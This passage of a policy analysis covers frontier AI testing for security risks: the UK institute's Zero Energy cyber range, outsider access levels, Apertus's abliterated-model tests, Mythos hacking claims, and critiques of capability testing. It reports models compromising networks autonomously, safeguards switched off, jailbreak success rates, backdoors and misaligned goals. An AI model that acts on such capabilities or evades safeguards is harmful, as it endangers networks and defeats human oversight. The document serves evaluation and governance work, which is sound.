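Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that the company knew how to build good tests, while the government understood the range of risks and could bring people together. When Scale asked which area of national security to start with, the government chose chemistry. This supports a modest version of the case for agencies, in which they decide what to test for and someone else writes the tests. Fenkell has a commercial reason to favour this arrangement, and he offered to repeat it in any field the government cares about.

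### The British network test

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has published much more. On 1 December 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest practice network it had built.

Such a network, called a cyber range, imitates an organisation's computers, and a model has to plan and carry out a long series of steps by itself. In April, the AI Security Institute had reported on an easier range called The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network with a deliberate way in. It said Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

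Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with a private security firm, SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. This time the builders left no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for the three models the institute tested, two of which succeeded:

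| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in the institute's equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The time of 5 hours 18 minutes and cost of $50 that led much of the press coverage come from GPT-6.2 Astra's single fastest run. Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Even that rate would be a very large advance on April.

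The test conditions limit what can be concluded from the result. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute switched off the safeguards that the public version has. The range had automatic defences, but no security team was watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether the models would have gone undetected. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

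The institute also set up the range in a way that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold.

This matters for the most serious claim based on the test. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber ability, its highest level, and the institute thinks its results support that rating. By OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack from beginning to end against a hardened target, given only a general goal. Zero Energy is good evidence for most of that, but weaker evidence for the first stage, getting into the network, because the error made that easier. In the next version, the institute plans to test the two stages separately, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

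The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more than they showed. It says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. The institute had expected the range to stay difficult for much longer, but models solved it the first time it was used.

This case shows some of the advantages that supporters claim for government testing. The institute tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards on risky cybersecurity help and extra checks on anyone who wanted fuller access, though it has not attributed those changes to the test. On the day the results came out, the NCSC published a response addressed to organisations of all kinds, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. A week earlier, it had found nothing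 new in the attacks that criminals were carrying out. The two judgements are compatible because the earlier one was about the tools attackers already had, not the best models with their safeguards off.

### Objections and the agencies' answers

**Participation in the American scheme is voluntary.** The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, defends the 30-day review over the 90 days proposed in a rejected draft. He argues that 30 days lets companies cooperate without delaying their releases.

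The British test suggests that he is right about automated cyber tests, at least when a suitable range already exists, since the institute needed only four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra. A laboratory trial with human novices would be much harder to fit into 30 days. A shorter review also does not help when a developer refuses to be reviewed. Agencies can download and test an open-weights model from such a developer, but by then attackers can download it too.

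Companies also face some pressure to agree to voluntary testing. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. A company that knows the government may do this has a reason to agree to testing. Bills in Congress would make some testing compulsory.

**The American order covers only cyber abilities.** This objection is more damaging, because the best argument for involving the agencies is their secret knowledge. That knowledge probably matters most for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, where governments have worked hardest to keep the details from spreading. Many cybersecurity experts work in the private sector, and the British institute built its hardest range with a private firm. The order therefore gives the NSA the field where outside experts are easiest to find.

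The administration can answer that cyberattacks were the urgent problem after Mythos, and that the NSA knows them well. The centre at NIST has also started work on chemistry. But the centre's agreement with Scale doesn't give anyone the power to designate dangerous chemistry models, and neither the order nor DualChem covers guiding drones, locating people or advising leaders in a crisis.

**The results are secret.** Cooley contrasts the classified benchmark with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying risk are public. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". The Associated Press report draws a comparison with car testing, in which government researchers crash cars, publish the data and set national standards.

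Testers have good reasons to keep the questions secret. Fenkell points out that models learn widely circulated tests, after which a high score means little. Scale has withheld DualChem's data for that reason. Questions about weapons, and their correct answers, may themselves be dangerous. Unlike a ranking of cars, a ranking of models by their skill at a harmful task could also help an attacker choose one.

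These reasons justify less secrecy than the NSA's scheme allows. The British institute named the models, gave their success rates and costs, and admitted its own error, and the NCSC's involvement didn't prevent publication. A result can be useful to the public without a description of the attack. Secrecy towards the developer is even harder to defend, because only the developer can change the model. Yet the order lets the NSA share its assessments only "as appropriate". The agency could pass on the score even if an explanation might reveal a secret source, which would be the best excuse for secrecy.

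Outsiders also need publication to notice mistakes, which government testers make too. Besides the error in Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute had to publish a technical incident report in August on an earlier cyber test that went wrong. The Congressional Research Service adds that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

**The testing agency may want to use the ability it finds.** The NSA shares its headquarters with US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". An agency that finds a model exceptionally good at breaking into networks may thus want both to use the model itself and to have the developer restrict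 it for everyone else.

Such an agency could bias the outcome without falsifying anything. It could keep quiet about a flaw found by the model so that it could exploit the flaw itself, or press for restrictions that left its own access intact. Its defenders can reply that wanting to use a model gives the agency a strong reason to measure it accurately. They can also point to the order's priorities. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the defence of federal and military networks first, and the order sets up a clearinghouse for sharing information about vulnerabilities. The memorandum requires any system the agencies adopt to be controllable and to operate within the law.

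That reply addresses concerns about accuracy better than concerns about disclosure, because an agency can measure a model accurately and still have reasons to withhold the results. Britain reduces this problem by having one body test and publish while another, the NCSC, advises. The separation is incomplete because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

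## The view that independent outsiders must be able to test

Testers have a conflict of interest whenever they have another stake in the result, as the NCSC does because it is part of GCHQ. Sometimes the developer and the government want the same result. If a company has just sold a model to a defence ministry, a bad report would embarrass both. Supporters of independent testing want someone independent of both to be able to examine the model and publish the findings.

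Outside checks are useful even when developers don't lie. A developer might run the same test several times and report the run it likes best. An outsider who can repeat the test on the same version of the model will soon see whether the result holds. Outsiders can also catch exaggeration, since a company may gain attention and customers by announcing that its model is frighteningly capable. But they can do this only if the developer gives them enough access and information.

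### How much access an outsider needs

The EU's code of practice tells developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* by separating three things an evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time.

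With black-box access, evaluators send the model requests and read its answers. The developer may also let them read the model's written reasoning, turn off its filters or use a version that doesn't refuse requests. With grey-box access, they can also train the model further on their own examples and see the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets them read and change the calculations inside the model.

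The probabilities matter because dangerous answers may be rare. Suppose a model gives a certain one-word answer once in a thousand attempts. Evaluators who ask a hundred times have about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). If they can read the probabilities, they can see the one-in-a-thousand chance directly. This works best for short answers, because a model can phrase a long one in many ways.

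The information covers the training data, the set-up in which people will use the model, the safeguards, and the developer's own test results. A developer can reveal more or less of each. For example, it might say only whether its test results agree with the outsiders' findings, as OpenAI once did for METR, an independent evaluation group. It could also describe its methods and sample sizes, or share the full reports and transcripts.

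Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | The developer's own results | When it might be enough | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Assertions about them | A minor update or a low-risk model | Whether there are obvious dangers; finding none is only basic reassurance |
| AL2 | Grey-box | A detailed account of the methods | A large jump in ability | A more reliable upper estimate of ability, and how well safeguards resist a well-informed attack |
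| AL3 | White-box | Full reports and transcripts | A release decision that depends on the test | Whether the model has abilities that its answers don't show, and whether the developer's reported results are right |

More of one kind of access doesn't fully make up for a lack of another. An evaluator who knows everything about the training data but can't look inside the model may still miss a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. An evaluator who receives thousands of pages four days before a report is due won't have time to read them all.

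All three levels allow at least 20 business days, the period given in the code as appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, so one of the leading developers fell short of even AL1 in the time it allowed. Charnock and colleagues equate AL1 with current "best practice". They also write that evaluators at AL1 would have too little time to repeat tests or design new ones, which seems inconsistent with four working weeks. The level seems to mix companies' current practice with the code's standards.

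Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on public information and may not know of all the access developers give. They believe companies could offer AL2 today, and some have already offered parts of it. OpenAI has let outsiders train models on their own data, for example, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have shown British and American government testers how their filters score requests. AL3 is more speculative. White-box methods have uncovered hidden behaviour in open models, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed one.

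### Apertus 1.5

Developers of an open-weights model have far fewer secrets to protect, since everyone will get white-box access on the day of release. Apertus 1.5 is an unusually open example because its developers published the training data and code as well as the weights. ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, built it with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the individual weights). CSCS (2026) announced the release on 24 July 2026, while the Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind the models, dates its post about them 14 October.

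Nobody can withdraw a model like Apertus after its release. It passed four million downloads in its first year (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). The developers therefore had to find any serious danger before releasing it.

In the technical report *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe testing what the models could do once someone had removed their refusals. They made "abliterated" versions, with the tendency to refuse disabled, and tested these alongside the ordinary versions for uses that assume a malicious person. With the ordinary versions, the testers pretended to have an innocent interest and kept up the pretence over several conversations.

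They ran every test in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian written in Cyrillic. They included Serbian because many people in Switzerland use it, it has a different alphabet, and models have less text to learn it from. Testing only in English would have missed two problems. The models refused fewer weapons requests in Serbian, and it was the only one of the five languages in which they did not consistently warn users about harmful health advice.

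Three outside organisations received early access to the models, including the abliterated versions. Two are part of the Swiss defence ministry. Spiez Laboratory, which belongs to the Federal Office for Civil Protection, examined CBRNE abilities (the E adds explosives), and the Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the defence procurement agency, assessed the models' overall risk. The third, Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, is a private security firm and tested hacking ability.

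The published threat models and findings for the areas closest to military use are short:

| Area | Imagined attacker | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| CBRNE weapons | A moderately sophisticated person trying to make an indiscriminate weapon at home | Abliterated versions gave realistic-looking recipes, but none that the testers examined was enough for household assembly or added to what is on the web |
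| "Dual use and insurgency" | Nobody specific; military knowledge that might help someone prepare a terrorist attack | No useful information in the cases examined |
| Cyberattack | Someone planning, supporting or hiding an attack | Limited use, well below other common open-weights models, with output too irregular in format to automate an attack |
| Information operations | Someone writing fake profiles, posts and articles in a less widely used language | The testers could not produce texts that escaped free online detectors |

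The CBRNE finding covers less than the name suggests. Xu and colleagues left out biological weapons because making them takes specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons because the parts are hard to obtain and assemble. That is reasonable for an attacker working at home, but the result provides no evidence about a better-equipped group. The researchers write that such tests matter for the most advanced models but are not a main concern for a medium-sized one.

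They compared the models' answers with the results of a shallow web search, which gives a rough estimate of uplift without a control group. The comparison requires someone who can tell a workable recipe from one that only looks right. Spiez Laboratory has that expertise, but the account of the tests doesn't include the laboratory's conclusions. Of the three outside organisations, Orange Cyberdefense is the only one whose findings on a specific area are summarised there, and the developers wrote that summary.

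The three-sentence entry on "dual use and insurgency" is the most relevant to military abilities but the least detailed. It omits the number of cases, their subjects and who marked the answers, so a reader can't tell whether anyone asked about drones, improvised weapons or small-unit tactics. It also doesn't describe an attacker or the steps of an attack, so it is closer to a topic label than a threat model. Xu and colleagues withhold their test criteria because malicious people could use them, though they offer the full review on request. That is a good reason to keep the questions secret, but it doesn't explain why they left out the number of questions or the markers' professions.

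The information-operations test is also weak evidence of safety, because people scrolling through social media don't usually run each post through a detector.

### From the tests to a release decision

The internal team wrote up its manual tests in a full report, and the safety and security lead added a recommendation on whether to release the models. Under the release rule, a single risk could block the release if it was both likely and severe, but none did.

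In several areas, the team justified its decision by comparing Apertus with other open-weights models. For example, it judged Apertus better than common rivals on health advice and less useful for hacking. This resembles the relative capability assessment that the Frontier Model Forum describes and has the same weakness. If attackers can already download something more capable, publishing Apertus probably adds little danger, but the comparison can't show that the other models were safe to publish.

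Apertus is also much less capable than the best models. According to CSCS, Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said it isn't meant to compete with private companies' frontier models. Its developers didn't design it to carry out long tasks by itself, and it can't combine its reasoning mode with outside tools. Its refusals are fairly easy to get past. Direct harmful requests to the smaller model succeeded 1.3 per cent of the time, but human-written jailbreaks succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues accept that the main protection against misuse is the models' limited ability.

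The case shows that a public project can bring in weapons and security specialists before release and give them a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. The hardest question, whether the developers would have withheld the model over a serious enough danger, remains open because nobody found one.

A separate exercise gives better evidence of what outsiders can catch. About 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tried the models a month before release to see whether they were ready for practical use, and found problems that internal testing had missed. One company, OnPrem.ai, found that a wrong setting caused the larger model to make up replies from an outside tool instead of waiting for them. This was a reliability fault, but it could also have spoiled a hacking test, because a model that invents the replies of the computer it is attacking will look less capable than it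 is.

### Checking Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview

Outsiders can do useful work even without access, but most people who doubted Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability couldn't test them, because the company had given the model only to selected organisations. A critic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complained of this and suspected that the company was "planting seeds in the hype garden".

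In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* The paper separates two abilities that Anthropic had mentioned together, both of which an attacker needs. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software. Exploit development means working out how to use a known weakness, for instance to run one's own program on someone else's computer.

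The review supported Anthropic on exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The review also explained why some people had seen little difference between the two models. Some of the published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Anthropic's partners received in April. Both models also scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks, which left little room for a gap to show. Outsiders could work this out without secret information by carefully checking which version each tester had used.

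Epoch AI still took many scores from the developers' own documents, and Anthropic built one of the four benchmarks that Epoch AI credits with much of the jump. The other three came from elsewhere, including the practice networks used in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, so the finding on exploits doesn't depend on Anthropic's claims alone.

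Epoch AI was less convinced about the new model's ability to discover flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. The increase could reflect more searching as well as a better model, because Anthropic had also given its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws. If people search ten times as hard and find three times as many flaws, their tool may be no better than the old one.

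Users' reports on Mythos Preview differed. Mozilla rated it on a par with elite security researchers. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from it, and their leader saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI cautions that the partner companies, which received free credits, aren't fully neutral. It concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging how serious flaws are.

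Not every outside institute agreed. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* concludes that Anthropic's own tests and independent ones point to significant advances in finding flaws too. A fairly simple experiment could do much to settle the question. Testers would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same software and the same budget, then count the real flaws each finds, but they would need access to both models.

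### Secret knowledge, time and leaks

Outsiders lack the agencies' secret knowledge, which limits what they can conclude about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But much of what they check is not secret, such as whether the testers used the right version of the model, made a fair comparison and ran the test enough times.

The Swiss project avoided the problem by inviting government specialists, which made the testing somewhat less independent. Spiez Laboratory and the Cyber-Defence Campus had no part in building Apertus, but they and the two universities all belong to the Swiss state. Only Orange Cyberdefense came from outside the state, and the developers decided who got access. Under a stricter version of the independent view, outsiders could apply to someone other than the developer for access.

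The shortage of time is easier to fix. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems. Outsiders who keep tests ready, as the British institute did, can learn a lot within days, but a new subject such as drone guidance would take much longer. Longer testing also requires more supervision by the developer's staff and may delay the release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluators end up testing a version the public never gets.

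Leaks are a more serious worry, especially with deeper access. Grey-box access may let someone work out a model's size and design from its output probabilities, and in extreme cases white-box access might help them recover the weights. Attackers could use a stolen list of ways past the filters. A dishonest evaluator could use the version without refusals to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

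Charnock and colleagues answer with precautions that other industries already use. The weights can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators work through a controlled connection or on site. Evaluators can have temporary accounts limited to what their task requires, and the system can log what they do. They can read sensitive documents in a supervised room and sign confidentiality agreements. One member of the developer's staff can handle all the evaluators' requests, which saves the other staff time.

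These measures probably make AL2 safe enough. They are less reassuring for AL3, partly because the software that would let outsiders study a model without exposing its secrets is still too slow and cumbersome for large-scale use. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that, since companies already volunteer for outside assessments, the benefits of wider access might outweigh the risks. This argument is weak because most of those assessments give outsiders only shallow access, so they are little evidence that companies would find deeper access worth the risk.

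Confidentiality agreements can also defeat the purpose of independent testing if they let the developer block publication, as OpenAI's contracts do. For developers' own test records, Charnock and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details that aren't central to the results. The same rule could apply to an outsider's report, so that the developer could remove a trade secret or a dangerous instruction but not the finding that the model had failed.

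## The view that testing models looks in the wrong place

Deeper access would help outsiders check a developer's tests, but some critics think the tests address the wrong problem. They disagree about which problem matters instead: who decides how much danger is acceptable, who uses the models, which machines testers overlook, or whether anyone can rely on the results. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, co-wrote two of the four main papers, so the four are not all independent.

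### Who may decide how much risk is tolerable

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered the mathematical analysis of risk. Starr separated the engineer's job of estimating how likely an accident is and how many people it would kill from the political question of how many deaths a society should accept in return for the benefits. In a democracy, engineers have no special authority over that question. Voters and legislators can debate a figure such as the upper limit Starr proposed for nuclear power, about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he thought matched the risks people already accept in everyday life.

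Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of taking over both jobs and using a supposed arms race with China to justify loose limits.

Company policies partly support this criticism. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve of them in December 2025. None explained how the company had chosen a tolerable level of risk, and almost none mentioned seeking outside guidance on it. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither company said what probability of such harm it would accept. The probability matters because a one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of killing 1,000 people means ten expected deaths a year, while a one-in-a-million yearly chance means one expected death every thousand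 years.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that in American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The EU's code of practice requires criteria for accepting risk, with a safety margin for errors in testing, but developers, not the regulator, write the criteria.

Khlaaf and West want new bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and courts, and they acknowledge that agreeing on limits can take years or decades. Defenders of company testing can reply that somebody has to decide in the meantime. OpenAI's paper on red teaming also asked for outsiders to set thresholds, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. But a temporary arrangement tends to become permanent if nobody has a deadline for replacing it.

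No test of a model can settle this dispute. If a trial found that a model raised novices' success rate at a dangerous task from 5 to 8 per cent, people would still have to decide whether that increase was too large.

### Capability tests and military safety engineering

Khlaaf and West also argue that the tests fall short of established military practice. In safety engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one environment. They accuse Google DeepMind of using the term for a way of setting safety targets, when a safety case is supposed to prove that a system meets a target already set. They compare AI benchmarks with aircraft certification, in which regulators approve a particular design under particular rules rather than "vehicles" in general. Khlaaf and West therefore see no reason to think that a model's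 score on general puzzles predicts how it will perform in a command post.

Their example of a proper target is the safety integrity level, which limits how often a safety function may fail when needed. The last column below shows how many consecutive trials without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that a system meets the level's minimum standard, if the trials are independent and resemble real use.

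| Level | Permitted failures | Flawless trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10% | 29 |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.01–0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001–0.01% | about 30,000 |

The AI Security Institute ran GPT-6.2 Astra twelve times on its hardest practice network, which wouldn't be enough even for level 1. An engineer needs more runs to learn how rarely a system fails its rightful user, but the institute was testing whether the model could succeed for an attacker, and a handful of successes can show that. Khlaaf and West dismissed many fears about models' abilities as speculative in 2025, but the fears about hacking, at least, are no longer speculative.

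Their complaint is much stronger when a military treats a capability score as proof that a system is fit for use. They cite Task Force Lima, which the US Defense Department created to work out how to evaluate generative AI. It tested general capabilities instead of building on traditional safety practice, and it ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

However, the old methods also need changes to work for AI. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that existing American guidance is generally adequate for a conventional flight-planning program but needs AI-specific additions for an AI targeting system. A national security commission quoted in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) had already called older test methods "not sufficient" for AI.

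In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight underlying assumptions. These can be summarized as four: testers can specify what the system will do, it stays the same, its parts behave as expected when combined, and people can supervise it. All eight hold less well for AI agents, which are models equipped with tools and memory to pursue a goal over many steps. For instance, an agent that remembers its earlier work is no longer quite the system that passed the test last month, even if nobody has updated it.

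Richard and colleagues still think testers can support narrower claims. Testers might show that an agent works within a defined mission, that other software blocks certain actions, and that the agent's results vary by a known amount from run to run. Some of this evidence has to come from monitoring the agent in service, and it should have an expiry date. Khlaaf and West are therefore right that a general model test can't clear a military system, but wrong to suggest that existing standards would be enough with little change.

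### Surveillance and targeting

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that fear of CBRN weapons has drawn attention away from how armies already use AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR).

The three researchers base their argument on personal data. Companies train general-purpose models on text and pictures from the internet, including details about private individuals that can also help an intelligence service identify and find people. Attackers can recover some training data by questioning a finished model, and the researchers found no reliable way to prevent this. A commercial model can therefore link data that companies gathered for advertising or search to a list of military targets. Limits on computing power don't prevent this, and they don't cover smaller models built for one military purpose.

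Khlaaf and colleagues want policymakers to treat personal data in training sets as a security risk and to require a record of where every part of a military AI system came from. They also ask whether armed forces could build their own models without relying on commercial ones, partly because an enemy could plant hidden faults in public training data.

In 2024 their evidence was indirect. They pointed to Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli targeting systems that they say contributed to many civilian deaths in Gaza, but acknowledged that none of these was a general-purpose model. They also overstated their case when they argued that limiting the release of weights is futile because attackers can extract a model's parameters through its public interface. One study they cited for this recovered only part of a model.

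The evidence has since become more direct. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) write in *Testing the Limits* that the United States used large language models, the kind behind chatbots, to identify and prioritise targets in Iran. Sarah Shoker used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey teaches international law at Utrecht. They also write that the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell still leave out military decision support and the law of war.

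Better model tests would address part of this criticism. Testers can measure how precisely a model locates a person, whether an attacker can use it to extract someone's address, or how often it mistranslates an intercepted call in Arabic. Anthropic's 2026 tests of locating people and of conventional weapons are a start. Developers can also defend their original priorities because one biological attack could kill far more people than misidentifying one target, although this defence is weaker when an army uses a system thousands of times.

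No model test can address other parts of the objection. Misuse testers imagine an attacker whom the developer wants to stop, but a defence ministry with a contract is a customer. A test also cannot show what that customer intends to use the model for. Hickey (2024), writing at OpenAI, observes in *The GPT Dilemma* that a model for customer support can be used for intelligence analysis.

Shoker and Dorsey therefore want testers to examine the model together with its data and screens, the people using it, the chain of command and the pace of work. A model that performs well on a benchmark gives little protection if its users have no time to notice its mistakes. In Gaza, some Israeli soldiers reportedly had only 20 seconds to check a target. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes, but this doesn't show how long anyone spent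 on each target because many teams work at once.

Organisers of an exercise could measure this by slipping wrong targets into a realistic stream, varying the time available and counting how many the operators caught. The US Defense Department has instead advertised speed, reporting that in an Army exercise new tools cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97 per cent. Shoker and Dorsey note that nobody has independently verified the figure, and that faster checking isn't necessarily more accurate.

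Even a good exercise can't make a commander act on its results. In *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, Küsters and Conradie see the main failure as human oversight that exists on paper but is undermined by incentives and people's habit of trusting machines. Fixing that takes orders, staffing and accountability.

### Small systems that nobody has to submit

A cheap drone can find a tank without using a chatbot. The title of Gupta and Reddie's *The LLM Mirage* (2026) refers to the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to build it. They report that Ukraine's military uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly a fourteenth as powerful as a leading data-centre chip. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is used to train image-recognition software to find radar and missile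 components on American and allied destroyers. Rajan and colleagues (2025) likewise describe AI as already built into uncrewed aircraft, surface vessels and submarines.

Such systems can change a war by making expensive equipment vulnerable to cheap weapons. They also fall far below computing thresholds such as the 10²⁶ operations in the 2023 American executive order. Neither OpenAI's red teamers nor the NSA, under its voluntary scheme, would see them.

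Gupta and Reddie would start by defining the harm. They count an AI system as weaponised if someone deliberately uses it, or could immediately use it, to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or substantially help with either. A crop-monitoring model that would need extensive retraining to spot military targets doesn't count. The definition sensibly doesn't depend on size, but "asymmetric advantage" is broad enough to cover intelligence analysis and logistics, so regulators would have to narrow that term before they could enforce the definition.

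They then propose benchmarks that specify the data, the scoring, the operating conditions and the hardware:

| Area | What evaluators would test | What they would score |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Whether a system can do dangerous design work, beyond answering questions about it | Predicted danger, novelty and feasibility |
| Cyber | Whether it can exploit flawed software in an isolated environment | Speed and success rate, with and without access to the code |
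| Military | Whether it can recognise targets or coordinate vehicles | Accuracy with degraded sensors, resistance to electronic warfare, completion of the task after losses |

Accuracy in target recognition has two parts, precision and recall. Suppose a set of pictures contains 100 radars, and a system marks 80 objects, 60 of which are radars. Its precision is 75 per cent (60 of 80) and its recall is 60 per cent (60 of 100). Low precision leads to attacks on the wrong things, and low recall to missed targets. A single combined score could hide low precision, which matters most to civilians.

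Evaluators would keep running these "live" benchmarks as technology changes. Chip makers seeking export licences would lend new hardware, and owners of large datasets would supply samples. Researchers would use both to build the best systems they could. If a dangerous ability appeared on mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would revise its export thresholds. A secure government computing facility would host the work. CAISI, as NIST's testing centre was then called, would run the tests, and independent researchers and civil society would help oversee them.

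This design partly solves the problem that a hostile military will never submit its drone software for review. Evaluators don't need that software if they can find out what anyone could build with the same parts. But they would have to build working prototypes of the systems they fear, and a leak could spread those prototypes. The centre also has little funding for so much work. Gupta and Reddie themselves warn that central testing could become a bottleneck, and that developers could tune systems to the benchmarks.

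Those who test large models have a good reply to the strongest version of this argument. The most capable hacking systems of 2026 are general-purpose models from leading developers, so watching those developers catches an important danger. Gupta and Reddie don't claim that computing power is irrelevant. A general model that writes good software may also help someone build a small targeting system. Testers can measure that help, but they'll miss the many small systems that people build without it.

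### Trust as the limit on military use

*Off Target* (2026), from the think-tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), predicts instead that trust will become the main constraint on military use of AI models as the models become more capable. Until recently, military users held back mainly because models weren't capable enough.

Unreliable weapons are an old problem. In 1991, a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let through an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers can trace a fault like that in conventional code, but they can't read a neural network's behaviour from its billions of learned numbers. CNAS worries most about misalignment, in which a model learns a goal other than the intended one. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a course. When they moved the coin, the program still went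 right. It had passed every earlier test because going right had always led to the coin. Making such a system more capable would only make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

War produces many situations that nobody thought to test, and an enemy will try to create more. Military work also requires secrecy and deception in some settings but not in others, which makes it harder to train a model to be honest where it should be.

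Of the four arguments, this one leaves the most room for model testing. CNAS wants realistic military test environments, independent evaluators, and exercises in which a red team plays a model working against its own operators. Testers would check whether the safeguards around the model detect and contain it. Such exercises are useful even if nobody can prove what the model's goals are. They can't guarantee that the model will behave well in every future battle, so commanders would still have to limit what it can reach and do.

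The sceptics disagree about how capable the models are. Khlaaf, writing after the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, still calls generative AI too flawed for targeting and says its accuracy is often 50 per cent. No single figure can describe every model and task, so evaluators would have to settle the disagreement by testing specific models on specific targeting tasks, using the poor images and incomplete reports that real operators receive.

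The prediction that distrust will hold armies back is weaker than the case for caution. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon called moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", and within months American forces used language models for targeting in Iran.

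## Which military abilities to test: targeting, conventional weapons and crisis decisions

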